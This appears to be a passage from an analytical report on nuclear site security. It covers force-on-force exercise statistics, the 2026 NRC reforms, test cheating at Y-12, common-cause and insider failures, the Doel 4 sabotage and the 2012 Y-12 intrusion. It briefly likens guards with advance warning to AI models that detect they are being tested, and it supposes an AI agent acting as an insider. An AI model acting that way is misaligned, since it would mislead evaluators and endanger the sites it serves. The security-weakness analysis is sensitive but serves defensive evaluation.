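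Since 2005, US law has required the NRC to evaluate security at nuclear plants at least once every three years, using force-on-force exercises. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) notes that the exercises must simulate the DBT "to the maximum extent practicable" and that the NRC must limit conflicts of interest that could affect the results.

In 2025, NRC inspections had two phases. Inspectors first walked the site, checked the number and positions of its defenders, and ran tabletop drills on a mock-up. They then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command.

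In the second phase, a mock adversary force carried out the scenarios. At a reactor, it tried to reach and pretend to destroy enough equipment to damage the core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear simulated the weapons. A second team of guards defended against the mock attack, while the plant's normal guards stayed on duty and took no part.

The DBT limits what the mock attackers may use and do. An exercise can therefore show whether guards can beat attackers of that kind, but it provides no evidence about how they would do against a stronger group.

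Inspectors placed each result in one of four categories.

| Result | What happened |
|---|---|
| Effective | The guards carried out the site's approved protective strategy effectively |
| Marginal | The guards saved the target set as a whole, but the attackers "destroyed" part of it before the guards neutralized them |
| Ineffective | The guards did not show that they could carry out the strategy effectively |
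| Indeterminate | Something abnormal, such as a serious failure of exercise control, made it impossible to judge the outcome |

At a plant that has two cooling pumps and needs only one, guards who stopped the attackers after they had wrecked one pump would get a marginal result. Guards who won by doing something outside their plan or training could get an indeterminate result, because the inspectors were testing the strategy and a lucky improvisation might not work again.

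After a failure, the NRC promptly reviews any serious deficiency. The operator takes compensatory measures where appropriate, such as posting extra guards, until it makes a permanent repair. All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to "Green" findings, the NRC's lowest grade. Green means very low significance and requires no further regulatory action once the operator has corrected the problem. That is a strange grade for a mock attack that the guards failed to handle, and the best defence of it is that a weakness matters much less if the operator corrects it quickly.

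### The results, and the tests of the 1990s

The NRC published its 2025 results in June 2026. Readers can compare them with the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 and its report for 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| Exercises held | 35 | 38 | 33 |
| Effective | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Indeterminate | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
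| Ineffective | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Cancelled | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Each inspection was supposed to include two exercises. The 2024 and 2025 figures fit this. In 2025, 33 exercises and three cancellations make 36, with two cancelled because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in government funding. For 2023, 18 inspections should have produced 36 exercises, but the NRC lists 35 and no cancellations, and the public version doesn't explain the difference. The 33 effective results that year also include a re-inspection, so they aren't all first attempts.

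Results in the 1990s were far worse. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that the NRC had tested 57 of the country's 68 nuclear plants by 1998. At 27 of them (47 percent), the guards failed to stop the mock attackers from achieving a simulated meltdown, even though owners had strengthened their security before the tests.

Failure rates are best compared by plant, since a plant with two exercises has two chances to fail. In 2025, at most two of 18 inspected sites (11 percent) had an ineffective exercise. If sites were still failing at the old rate, two or fewer failures in 18 would occur only about once in 700 times, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. Lyman, a critic of the NRC, agrees that plants have improved a lot and estimates that 5 to 10 percent now fail each year. The reports for 2023 to 2025 list three ineffective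 exercises in 55 inspections, which supports the lower end of his range.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from better defence. The tougher DBT that followed September 2001 should have made the tests harder, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the agency also relaunched the programme in 2004 and has revised it several times since. Operators have now been through seven three-year cycles, long enough to learn what inspectors look for, and only some of what they learned would help in a real attack.

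### What 33 exercises can show

Two ineffective results in 33 exercises is a failure rate of 6 percent, but with so few exercises the true rate could be quite different. If it were 20 percent, two or fewer failures would still occur about once in 40 such years. The usual 95 percent confidence interval excludes true rates that would produce so few failures, or so many, less often than that, which puts its upper limit at about 20 percent.

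| Count | Observed rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises in 2025: 2 of 33 | 6% | 0.7% to 20% |
| Ineffective or marginal in 2025: 3 of 33 | 9% | 2% to 24% |
| Ineffective in 2023–2025: 3 of 106 | 3% | 0.6% to 8% |

The 2025 figures are compatible with guards failing anywhere from almost never to one time in five. They also don't show that security got worse after 2024, when no exercise was ineffective, because chance could easily produce a rise from zero failures to two.

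Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat every exercise as independent. Two exercises at one plant share the same walls and plans, and probably many of the same guards. If the second exercise added no new information, the 2025 result would amount to two failures in 18, with a range of 1 to 35 percent. The right range is probably between that one and the one that assumes independence. The three-year failure rate also depends on the five indeterminate results. If the guards would have lost all five, it would be 8 in 106 instead of 3.

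The evidence for a single plant is much weaker. A plant whose guards would lose one attack in five has a 64 percent chance of passing two exercises in a row. As with sensor tests, an operator would need 29 straight successes to support a P(E) of 0.9 with 95 percent confidence. At two exercises every three years, that would take more than 43 years, and the guards, the walls and the DBT would all change in that time.

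The exercises also aren't a random sample of attacks. Inspectors choose scenarios that target weak points a less informed attacker might miss, which probably raises the failure rate. Each year's results cover only about a third of the plants, although a full cycle covers them all.

Advance notice helps the guards in an exercise because they know an attack is coming, while guards on an ordinary night may have gone years without a real intruder. The mock attackers also can't be killed, so they may take risks that real attackers would avoid, and the guards may do the same. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so analysts can't correct for them.

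Putting 94 percent into the formula as P(E) for American plants would therefore be a mistake. The exercises are more valuable for finding particular faults. If a mock attack shows that guards can't see one corner of a building, the operator can fix the blind spot after a single exercise, without any statistics.

### Warnings and artificial rules

Advance warning can make an exercise's result misleading even if all the participants follow the rules. In the simple combat model, six guards who arrive in two groups win 84 percent of the time. If they know which building the attackers will choose, they can gather nearby and win 96 percent of the time. The site's score goes up, although its guards are no better. Evaluators of AI models have a similar problem when a model can detect that it is being tested.

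Y-12 held a mock attack in June 2003 to obtain realistic data for its security plan. The Energy Department's Office of Inspector General investigated the test and reported its findings in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). Shortly before the test, two guards had been able to watch computer simulations of all four attack scenarios, according to an inspector general memorandum in POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*.

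Test details had also leaked in earlier years, when guards learned in advance which building and wall the mock attackers would hit, what their target was, and whether they would use a diversion. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reported evidence of cheating at Y-12 over two decades. Before some tests, people had set up barricades to change the outcome, and guards had departed from their response plan to perform better.

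Such a leak can do harm after the exercise ends. The site wanted to use the 2003 data in its security plan, so an inflated P(N) could have led planners to think they needed fewer guards than they did. Having no result would have been safer, because planners would have known they lacked data.

In 2012 another test leaked at Y-12, this time a written one. After protesters broke into the site that July, the department sent inspectors to examine the guards. At about 11 p.m. on 29 August, one inspector found a copy of the next day's test, with the answers, in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. The department suspended testing and rewrote the questions.

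The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how the test reached the guards. The inspectors had sent it by encrypted email to "trusted agents", people who may see test material in advance, to ask whether the questions suited the site. One of these agents worked for B&W, the company that operated Y-12. B&W forwarded the test to a manager at WSI-Oak Ridge, the guard contractor, who was not a trusted agent. He passed it to two of his officers, and one of them sent it to the shift captains as a study aid. It then spread to lieutenants and ordinary guards.

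Everyone at the guard company denied any intention to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence that they were lying but found the denials hard to believe, because the document had "test" in its heading. One officer had also warned colleagues by email that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions "in hand during an audit". He later said he had only meant that the material was sensitive. The records the company handed over included a copy of his email without the words about an audit. He called the omission an accident, and the company dismissed him. Investigators could not establish whether it was an accident or a cover-up.

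The inspector general and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for Y-12, disagreed about the cause. NNSA blamed a contractor official who had abused his position as a trusted agent. The inspector general also blamed weak federal oversight. The federal security official who received the test said that commenting on it wasn't his role, which left the contractor to review a test of its own performance. The inspectors said that federal staff at many sites didn't know enough about guard operations to comment on such tests.

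NNSA was right that someone had broken the rules, although the rules were vague. The emails didn't include instructions to limit who saw the test, and the department's order on trusted agents didn't mention written tests. But only the inspector general's explanation accounts for why the contractor had the questions. It also suggests that the problem extended beyond Y-12. A B&W official said he had shared inspection material with guard managers in a similar way at another high-security site, where nobody had caught it. The inspectors have since started using emails that recipients can't forward, and in at least one case they checked a test in person.

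Exercises are unrealistic even when the secret is kept. Nobody can fire live rounds or blow open a door, so referees must decide who would have died and how long a breach would have taken, and they sometimes stop the action. The NRC's staff acknowledge that these pauses and simulations can skew the results. The distortion can favour either side. A plant that fails will naturally blame the referees, and because it will sometimes be right, real failures are easier to dispute.

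### The changes of July 2026

The NRC began changing its inspections before the current round of reforms. Until the end of 2025, it led two exercises at each plant every three years. In January 2026, it cut this to one and began closer inspections of an exercise that each plant runs itself. The commissioners approved this plan in 2024.

The NRC's staff proposed further changes in February 2026, citing instructions to become more efficient in the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the deployment of new reactors, and Executive Order 14300, which required the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. The commissioners approved most of the proposals in April, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), and most took effect on 1 July.

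Inspectors will no longer rate an exercise "effective" or "ineffective", and a bad result will no longer count as a finding against the plant. Plants may also write their own scenarios, but the NRC must approve them and still chooses the target sets, the direction of the attack and the DBT capabilities to test. NRC staff expect most plants to write their own.

The NRC's staff proposed returning to two agency-led exercises in a single visit, because one exercise can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners rejected the proposal and kept the number at one. They also decided that after the 2026–2028 cycle the agency would stop leading exercises and instead observe a single exercise run by the plant. The staff must produce a plan for this change by June 2028.

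Routine security inspections now use four procedures instead of eleven, and the staff estimated that the time needed at each plant would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, even with two exercises. Resident inspectors, who work at the plants full time, now check daily security operations. Cybersecurity inspections now take place every three years instead of every two.

The staff justify the longer gap by citing better compliance, and the figures partly support them. Cybersecurity inspections at power plants averaged 2.9 findings each in 2023, 2.1 in 2024 and 1.6 in 2025. But in June 2025 the NRC told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples, which could have reduced the count by itself. Cybersecurity still accounted for two-thirds of all security findings at power plants that year.

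#### Whether plants should run their own tests

The NRC's staff argue that pass-or-fail labels created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over scenarios. They would rather have plants look for weaknesses and correct them, as plants already do in emergency drills. The nuclear industry agrees. The Y-12 cases lend some support to this argument, because people have less reason to cheat on a test they can't fail. Removing the labels also spares plants little penalty, since in recent years ineffective exercises led only to the lowest grade of finding.

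The change hurts the public more than it helps the plants. The staff acknowledge that the annual report to Congress will have to change because the NRC will no longer formally decide the outcome of each exercise. Without those decisions, nobody outside the agency can update the table of results or compare future years with the 1990s. The NRC could have dropped the finding and still formally decided each outcome.

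Lyman objects most strongly to letting plants run the exercises. The industry made a similar proposal before September 2001, and David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests, called it "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman considers the new version legally dubious and notes that the NRC's staff never offered it as an option, which the staff paper confirms. The legal question is less clear. The law requires the NRC to conduct evaluations that include exercises, and the agency could argue that watching an exercise is a way of evaluating it. It would be harder to argue that conflicts of interest are limited when a plant designs and runs its own test.

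Until the end of 2028, the NRC's power to choose the targets and reject a weak script offers some protection, though its staff still expect the quality of scenarios to vary between plants. After 2028, a plant may have to supply the mock attackers too, and the commissioners have asked the staff to look for unintended consequences of the NRC no longer providing them. Attackers who work for the plant might know the site better than outsiders, which would make them more dangerous opponents, but their employer would prefer them to lose.

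The staff are separately considering a limit on how many DBT capabilities a single exercise may use. The industry is drafting the scoring system, based on one that the Energy Department uses. The staff argue that the limit would keep scenarios realistic and reasonable for a private guard force to face. Some form of this limit is sensible, because a DBT may list both boats and trucks without implying that every group would bring both. An exercise with only one of them can still be a fair test. But the NRC would then need to test different combinations over time, which is difficult with only one exercise every three years.

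The staff also plan to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, and to assess them through other inspections instead. Fairness is a valid concern if a bad simulation would make the result meaningless, but it is a poor reason to leave out a tactic that would be just as unfair in a real attack.

The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they see significant declines in performance, but a decline would be hard to detect with so few exercises. If 18 plants a year each hold one exercise and 3 percent end in failure, the NRC will see about one failure every two years. If the rate doubled, it would see about one a year, and it could take several years to distinguish the increase from chance.

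## Faults and insiders that defeat several layers at once

EASI multiplies the chances that successive sensors fail to raise an alarm, and the programs that search for the weakest route do the same. This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one sensor's failure does not make the next more likely. But several layers often share an alarm station, power supply or maintenance crew, so a single fault can weaken them all. Employees can also get through several layers that would stop a stranger, because their badges give them access.

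### What the layers share

Suppose a route has five sensors, all placed early enough for the guards to respond. Each has a P(D) of 0.9 and a P(C) of 0.9, so it has a 0.81 chance of raising an alarm and a 0.19 chance of failing to. If the failures are independent, the chance of no alarm is 0.19 to the fifth power, which is about 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000.

Now suppose all five alarms reach the guards over the same radio. When the radio is down, the guards receive no alarm, however well the sensors work. The overall chance of no alarm is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1⁵), or about 0.10, which is roughly 400 times higher.

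| Timely sensors | No alarm, if all failures are independent | No alarm, if communication fails for every sensor together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.0069 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.00025 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.00000006 | 0.100 |

More sensors can't bring the last column below 0.10, but a second radio could. If the second radio failed one time in ten, independently of the first, the figure would fall to about 0.01.

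The versions of EASI that allow only one chance to communicate avoid this mistake. The choice of version matters most at sites with many good sensors, where the original formula gives a nearly perfect score.

Assessment has the same weakness because every sensor sends its alarms to the same station. An operator there who has learned to dismiss alarms weakens all the layers at once. Broken cameras and misjudged alarms had this effect at Y-12 in 2012.

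Underfunding a shared maintenance budget weakens several layers more gradually. Suppose each of five sensors misses 5 percent of intruders when the site is well maintained and 55 percent when it is neglected, and the site is neglected a tenth of the time. Each sensor then misses 10 percent on average, and an analyst who assumed independence would expect all five to miss one intruder in 100,000. They would actually miss about one in 200, because neglect degrades all the sensors at the same time.

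A power failure can disable detection and delay at the same time if sensors, lights and electric locks share one supply. Every route depends on the same guards, so a diversion that draws them away lowers P(I) on all routes and may also lower P(N).

These figures also assume that the attacker arrives on a random night. If he knows when the radio is down or can disable it, the chance of no alarm is close to 1. An attacker has good reason to look for anything the layers share, since disabling it can defeat several of them at once.

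### Why an insider has no single route

The IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) defines an insider as someone with authorized access to nuclear material, a site or sensitive information who could commit or assist a malicious act. The definition covers staff at every level, contractors, visiting inspectors and emergency crews. The guide is about people, but an AI agent with its own login could be in a similar position.

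According to the IAEA, insiders have at least one of three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. One may be enough. A headquarters manager who seldom visits a site could still have the authority to send it a false delivery order. Active insiders may open doors, ignore alarms or use force. An insider can also be unwitting, like an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email and gives an attacker access to the network.

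Path analysis treats an attack as a timed sequence of steps, but an insider's attack doesn't have to follow one. An insider might tamper with one piece of equipment, wait to see whether anybody notices, and continue months later. He might also steal small amounts of material and hide them on site until they add up to a quantity that would have had much stronger protection. The IAEA therefore accepts that routes and timings may be useless for analysing an insider's attack.

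If an insider tampers with a pump in March and completes the sabotage in June, it hardly matters whether the guards take five minutes or ten to respond. The operator has three months to act, but only if someone identifies the first act as tampering and traces it. The critical detection point then depends on how fast the site can investigate.

Neutralization also has a different meaning for a non-violent insider. The IAEA considers him neutralized once somebody identifies him, because he would probably stop if he thought he was likely to be identified. He may accept that the site will discover the act, provided it cannot tell who was responsible.

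Repeated thefts give the operator more chances to catch the thief. If each of 50 small thefts had an independent 2 percent chance of detection, the operator would have a 64 percent chance of catching the thief. The IAEA asks evaluators to allow for this effect, but they should do so cautiously. If the thief escapes notice because the scales cannot register such a small loss, repeating the theft does not make detection more likely.

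### Vetting, watching and dividing the work

Vetting aims to keep dangerous people out. The IAEA recommends checking applicants' identity and qualifications, then looking for debts, grievances, addictions and other possible motives, as far as national law allows. Because people's circumstances change, it also recommends repeating the checks, more often for network administrators and people who handle nuclear material than for human resources staff.

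A Belgian case shows why repeated vetting matters. *Nuclear Security in Times of Crisis* (Chapman, Earnhardt et al., 2021) describes a weld inspector who had access to sensitive areas of the Doel nuclear plant until he left for Syria in November 2012. He had allegedly passed his security check after becoming radicalized. The Belgian regulator, FANC, now includes follow-up of staff after screening in the insider threat programme that its guidance requires operators to have (FANC, 2024). The layers also share the same vetting, since every door that opens to a badge relies on it.

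The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with sensitive material or equipment. The IAEA wants both people to have a clear view of each other and of the material. It also wants them trained well enough to recognize an unauthorized act, since a guard who doesn't understand the process can watch a theft without realizing it.

Much of the two-person rule's strength depends on the two workers being independent of each other. If one worker in a thousand were willing to steal, two workers chosen at random would both be willing about once in a million pairings. But a thief who can choose his partner will choose an accomplice. Long-standing partners may also stop watching each other closely. Rotating the pairs, as the IAEA advises, helps with both problems, though a small specialist team may not have enough people to do it.

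Operators can also divide areas, duties, working hours and information so that no one person has everything needed for an attack. An insider then has to go somewhere or do something outside his normal job, which colleagues are more likely to notice. He may still have to pass several separate checks, much as an outsider has to get through several layers.

### Detecting a theft afterwards

Material accounting can reveal a theft that every guard and camera missed, though perhaps weeks later. Sicherman's *Evaluating Late Detection Capability Against Diverse Insider Adversaries*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, models how the chance of discovery grows with time. Late detection can speed recovery, stop a series of thefts, and help officials judge whether someone who claims to have stolen material is bluffing, but it can't prevent a one-time theft.

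The analyst lists the checks that might reveal a loss, such as a daily check, a monthly inventory and a yearly audit. For each check and type of insider, experts estimate the probability that the check will detect the loss the first time it is done and, if it fails, the second time. These estimates can differ greatly between types of insider. For example, if a custodian does the daily check alone, it has effectively no chance of revealing his own theft.

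Sicherman then fits a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for failure rates that change with time. If *T* is the interval between checks, the probability that a repeated check has revealed the theft by time *t* is:

P(*t*) = 1 − e^(−(*a* × *t*/*T*)^*b*), for *t* ≥ *T*

The two expert estimates determine *a* and *b*. Before the first interval is over, the model raises the probability in a straight line from zero. The curve allows for the fact that a falsified record that survives one inventory will probably survive the next. Sicherman's example has a 50 percent chance of detection at the first check and 10 percent at the second. Extending three possible trends to 60 checks gives very different results:

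| Assumption about later checks | Chance at the third check | Chance of detection within 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Each stays at 10 percent | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| Each is weaker than the last (Weibull) | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| None has any value | 0 | 0.55 |

Practitioners considered the top row too optimistic, and Sicherman chose the middle one as a compromise. It may still be too optimistic, because the curve always rises towards certainty, while a thief who controls the records may be safe from that check for as long as he keeps his job.

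The model again assumes that different kinds of check are independent when it combines them. If three independent checks each have a 50 percent chance of revealing a loss, together they have an 87.5 percent chance. But if all three rely on the same false record, the chance may be only 50 percent. An inventory by people from outside the department, using their own measurements, is more useful than another check against the same record.

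### The sabotage of Doel 4

Material accounting does not help against sabotage in which nothing leaves the site. On 5 August 2014, someone at Doel 4, a power reactor near Antwerp, opened a valve by hand and drained 65,000 litres of the steam turbine's lubricating oil. The valve was meant to empty the oil into a reservoir in case of fire, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that the oil took 37 minutes to drain.

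The valve was normally padlocked, and Chapman and colleagues report that the saboteur discarded the lock. He also turned the valve's sign so that it still read "closed", according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. The turbine seized. The reactor shut down automatically, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014), which the next day corrected early reports that staff had shut it down. The plant restarted on 19 December, according to *Doel 4*, a statement by its operator, Electrabel.

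Published costs differ partly because they cover different things. VRT NWS gave an estimate of €30 million for repairs, Chapman and colleagues put damage and lost income at about €130 million, and BRF puts the total at just under €140 million.

Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area. No camera covered the valve. BRF, citing the newspaper L'Echo, reports that the plant had not properly matched badge access to each worker's needs, which left too many possible suspects. The investigation lasted seven years and ended without charges.

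Nobody has established the motive either. In December 2014, investigators were examining terrorism as a possible motive, but nobody claimed responsibility, and they had not ruled out an employee with a grudge. In a book, the energy specialist Alex Polfliet points to two Doel workers who joined Islamic State in Syria. Chapman and colleagues found that one of them had worked for the same subcontractor as the weld inspector but had no access to nuclear facilities. The inspector had left almost two years before the sabotage.

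The fence and the guards outside were irrelevant to this attack, and only the padlock delayed it. An analyst looking for ways to cause a radioactive release might also have left out the turbine, which is in the non-nuclear part of the plant. The reactor was unharmed, which helps explain how an IAEA review team could call Belgium's physical protection "robust" three months later. But the defences failed the IAEA's test for a non-violent insider, because nobody identified him.

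There may have been warnings. According to The Brussels Times, investigators found evidence of glue in locks and of someone shutting off pumps. BRF reports two attempts to sabotage pumps in the weeks before August. If one person was responsible for all of this, which nobody has shown, the operator had weeks rather than 37 minutes to stop him. The IAEA advises operators to examine minor irregularities together, because the combination may reveal an attack in preparation.

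Chapman and colleagues report that the regulator later acknowledged it had spent the previous decade concentrating on external threats. Belgian plants added cameras and extended the two-person rule to more areas. Electrabel also fitted extra locks and closed some areas to staff. Cameras could have made the list of suspects much shorter, although they can't stop anyone from turning a valve.

### Attacks through computers

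Computer access can give an outsider some of an insider's advantages. The IAEA warns that someone with privileged access could remotely interfere with physically separate equipment all at once, so putting two pumps in different rooms may not protect them if one network controls both.

Gordon and Wyss compared two ways of scoring a site whose sensors and locks depend on computer networks. They assumed that the attacker hacks first, knows whether he has succeeded, and can then completely defeat everything the network controls. Their test site had a fence, a portal and a vault, and they used EASI for the physical part of both methods.

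The Expected Value Approach multiplies the detection probability or delay of each affected element by the chance that the network resists the hack. The Bounding Analysis Approach removes the affected elements altogether, recalculates the physical score, and then combines it with the chance that the hack fails:

P(E) = 1 − (1 − P(EP)) × (1 − P(EC))

P(EP) is the chance that the remaining physical defences stop the attacker, and P(EC) is the chance that the network keeps him out. Suppose one network with a P(EC) of 0.5 controls every sensor, and each sensor is timely and has a P(D) of 0.9.

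| Sensors on the network | P(E), Expected Value | P(E), Bounding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

With five sensors, the Expected Value method gives a falsely reassuring result because it repeats the mistake of assuming independence, treating one hack that disables all the sensors as five separate weaknesses. Gordon and Wyss found that its estimates could be higher or lower than those of the Bounding method. They preferred the Bounding method because it compares hacking with a purely physical attack and shows when the attacker would switch between them. If the physical defences are poor, the attacker has no reason to hack the network, so a better firewall would be a waste of money.

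Despite its name, the Bounding method can also overrate a site, because it treats a failed hack as the end of the attack. The four-route site from earlier stops 65 percent of physical attacks if the guards always win. If an attacker has a 40 percent chance of silencing all its sensors, the method scores the hacking route at 0.60. But if a failed hack goes unnoticed, the attacker can still try the fence and the wall. His overall chance of success is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.35, or 0.61, so the site's true score is 0.39.

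*Critical Infrastructure Systems of Systems Assessment Methodology* (DePoy, Phelan and colleagues, 2006), from a follow-up Sandia project, keeps the scheme of detection, delay and response but also accounts for a site's ability to recover before serious harm occurs. One test case compared a high-security facility whose network had no outside connection with the same facility after an insider had connected the network to the outside.

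PACRAT, a program from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, maps rooms and computer access levels together. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, by MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, describes a simulated attacker who can move between the two, for example by entering a room to reach a computer and then using that computer to open a door elsewhere. The model represents shared faults directly instead of including them in an average, so one action can weaken every safeguard of a given type. If the attacker takes over the server that controls access, for instance, all the locks that depend on it may open.

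The program runs many random attacks and records which routes succeed. At one site, MacDonald and colleagues found that the defences were much better than the operators had realized, because the alarm and access control systems were separate and an attacker who took over one did not automatically gain control of the other.

The computer side of the model has much weaker data. Physical testers have measured how long doors and fences delay intruders, but MacDonald and colleagues say that similar figures for computer safeguards are not widely available. In their illustrative inputs, they assign the same delays and the same 25 percent chance of detection to a firewall, two-factor authentication and a network access control program. Results based on such placeholders can show which systems depend on each other, but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

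PACRAT simulates an insider by starting the attacker further inside the site. This accounts for the insider's access, but not for the authority to give orders or the freedom to spread an attack over months.

### Repairing the model

The simplest correction is to split each failure probability into a part that affects one sensor and a part that affects them all, as reactor safety engineers do for pumps and valves. In the five-sensor example, if one communication failure in ten affected every sensor, the chance of no alarm would be about 0.010, some 40 times the independent figure. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would still be five times the independent figure. A rough estimate of the shared part is therefore better than assuming it is zero.

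Engineers can use breakdown records to estimate what share of pump failures have a common cause, but these records are little help in predicting failures that someone causes on purpose. An analyst can therefore also score the site with each shared system switched off in turn. If losing one radio reduces P(I) from 0.99 to zero, the operator should fix that dependence before debating exactly how likely the loss is. The test covers only the shared systems the analyst has found.

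Insiders need a separate analysis. The IAEA suggests pairing each target with a type of insider, then listing the actions he would have to take and every measure he would encounter. An operator doing this would probably ask who can reach a valve alone and whether anyone could later prove it, questions that don't come up when tracing a path from fence to target.

Collusion is harder to cover. A site with 500 insiders has 124,750 possible pairs, not counting groups of three or help from outside. The IAEA acknowledges the difficulty and suggests evaluating the measures that make collusion harder, such as surveillance and dividing up the work. This is practical, but it produces no score comparable with P(E), so an operator can't use it to decide whether to spend the next million on a fence or on more staff for the two-person rule.

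Scenario reviews can include attacks that don't fit a path or a list of insider types. The IAEA wants these reviews to cover evacuations, combined computer and physical attacks, and attempts to obstruct the response. For example, a false emergency could empty a building, distract the guards and give an insider a reason to be outside his normal area. The IAEA also wants response procedures to assume that one of the responders could be an adversary.

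A review depends on what its participants can imagine, and security staff who have spent years thinking about outsiders may overlook the turbine hall. Maintenance workers and plant operators should also take part, because they know which equipment a person could damage unobserved during an ordinary shift.

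## The 2012 intrusion at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12 with bolt cutters and reached the outer wall of the building where the plant stores highly enriched uranium. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had long been known as one of the most secure sites in the country. Its perimeter sensors set off alarms while the activists were still cutting the fences, but the guards who handled them did not realize anyone was there.

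### What happened that night

The activists were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun; Michael Walli, a 63-year-old gardener; and Greg Boertje-Obed, a 57-year-old housepainter. Both men were Army veterans. According to *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), a column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by two POGO staff members, the site held 300 to 400 metric tons of bomb-grade uranium, and its guards could use deadly force against trespassers. The three knew they were risking their lives. Rice told POGO that they never really believed they would get past the first perimeter fence, which they wrongly assumed was electrified.

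The intruders came from a ridge on the north side of the plant, according to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site. Official accounts differ on how many fences they cut. The Energy Department's inspector general counted three around the uranium building, while a federal appeals court counted four in all, probably because it included a fence further out.

The times in the public record are too rough to show how long the activists were inside before a guard reached them. At a hearing published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the subcommittee chairman put the break-in at about 4:20 a.m. According to the column in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, guards responded at about 4:30.

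At the wall, the activists spray-painted antiwar slogans, hung banners and crime tape, splashed blood, sang hymns and struck a corner of the building with small hammers, according to the Sixth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015). Guards heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers. When an officer finally drove up, the activists offered him bread, read him a prepared message and surrendered.

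A supervisor then arrived and took control of the activists, and a lieutenant locked down the whole protected area. Tactical teams and armoured vehicles deployed, and guards searched for other intruders. The activists had done about $8,000 of damage.

### Detection, delay and response

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) came out a month later. It describes failures in detection, delay and response, the worst of them in the assessment of alarms.

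An officer at a post inside the building, next to the point of entry, responded to the alarm by using a pan-tilt-zoom camera. By then two of the activists had come through a hole in the outermost fence and were cutting the next one. The camera showed them, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or viewing glass.

Site procedures allowed guards to assess alarms with a movable camera only if it was locked in position, but guard officials believed that any camera was acceptable. The fixed camera covering that area had been out of service for about six months. A second device had lost a feature that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the perimeter zone. Nobody could tell the inspector general how long the feature had been broken, because testers had checked only that the device was sending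 a signal.

Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical, and department rules required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. A senior contractor official at Y-12 first said critical repairs had to be finished in five to ten days, then acknowledged that this was a goal, not a requirement.

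NNSA had planned an extra barrier around the building to delay intruders but dropped it before construction ended in 2008. One official defended the decision by citing the building's strength. Others attributed it to the budget and pointed out that other protected areas had the barrier. The inspector general concluded that similar barriers would have complicated or delayed the intrusion and might have prevented it.

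A barrier that stopped people with bolt cutters would certainly have helped, but one that only slowed them might have helped much less, because the guards were not using the time they already had. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists column suggests that the hammering eventually brought an officer. If so, a slower crossing would also have delayed the hammering.

The response began late because nobody promptly sent an officer to look, though the guard force knew several alarms had gone off. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle for a while to take a phone call from a supervisor. He told investigators he did not notice the activists until they walked up to him. According to the inspector general, he did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them walk about and take things from their backpacks. The supervisor asked the officer to keep watch while he put on protective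 gear, but the officer kept looking elsewhere.

Supervisors used cell phones to dispatch the first and second responders, although site rules made the encrypted radio system the main channel. A radio call would have reached the whole team at once and been recorded. Because the cell phone calls were not recorded, managers had no complete record of what the guards said to each other that night.

### Why the guards dismissed the alarms

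Y-12's guards were used to false alarms. At a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Security* (2013), Representative Jim Cooper of Tennessee said the alarm system produced hundreds of them a day. According to Oak Ridge Today's account of an earlier hearing, animals caused many of the false alarms, which might have "numbed" the guards.

Suppose a site has 200 false alarms a day and one real intrusion every ten years. Only about one alarm in 730,000 would be real, and an officer who dismissed every alarm could work a whole career without making a mistake. If a guard took ten minutes to check each alarm in person, the checks would take 33 hours of guard time a day, more than one patrol could provide around the clock.

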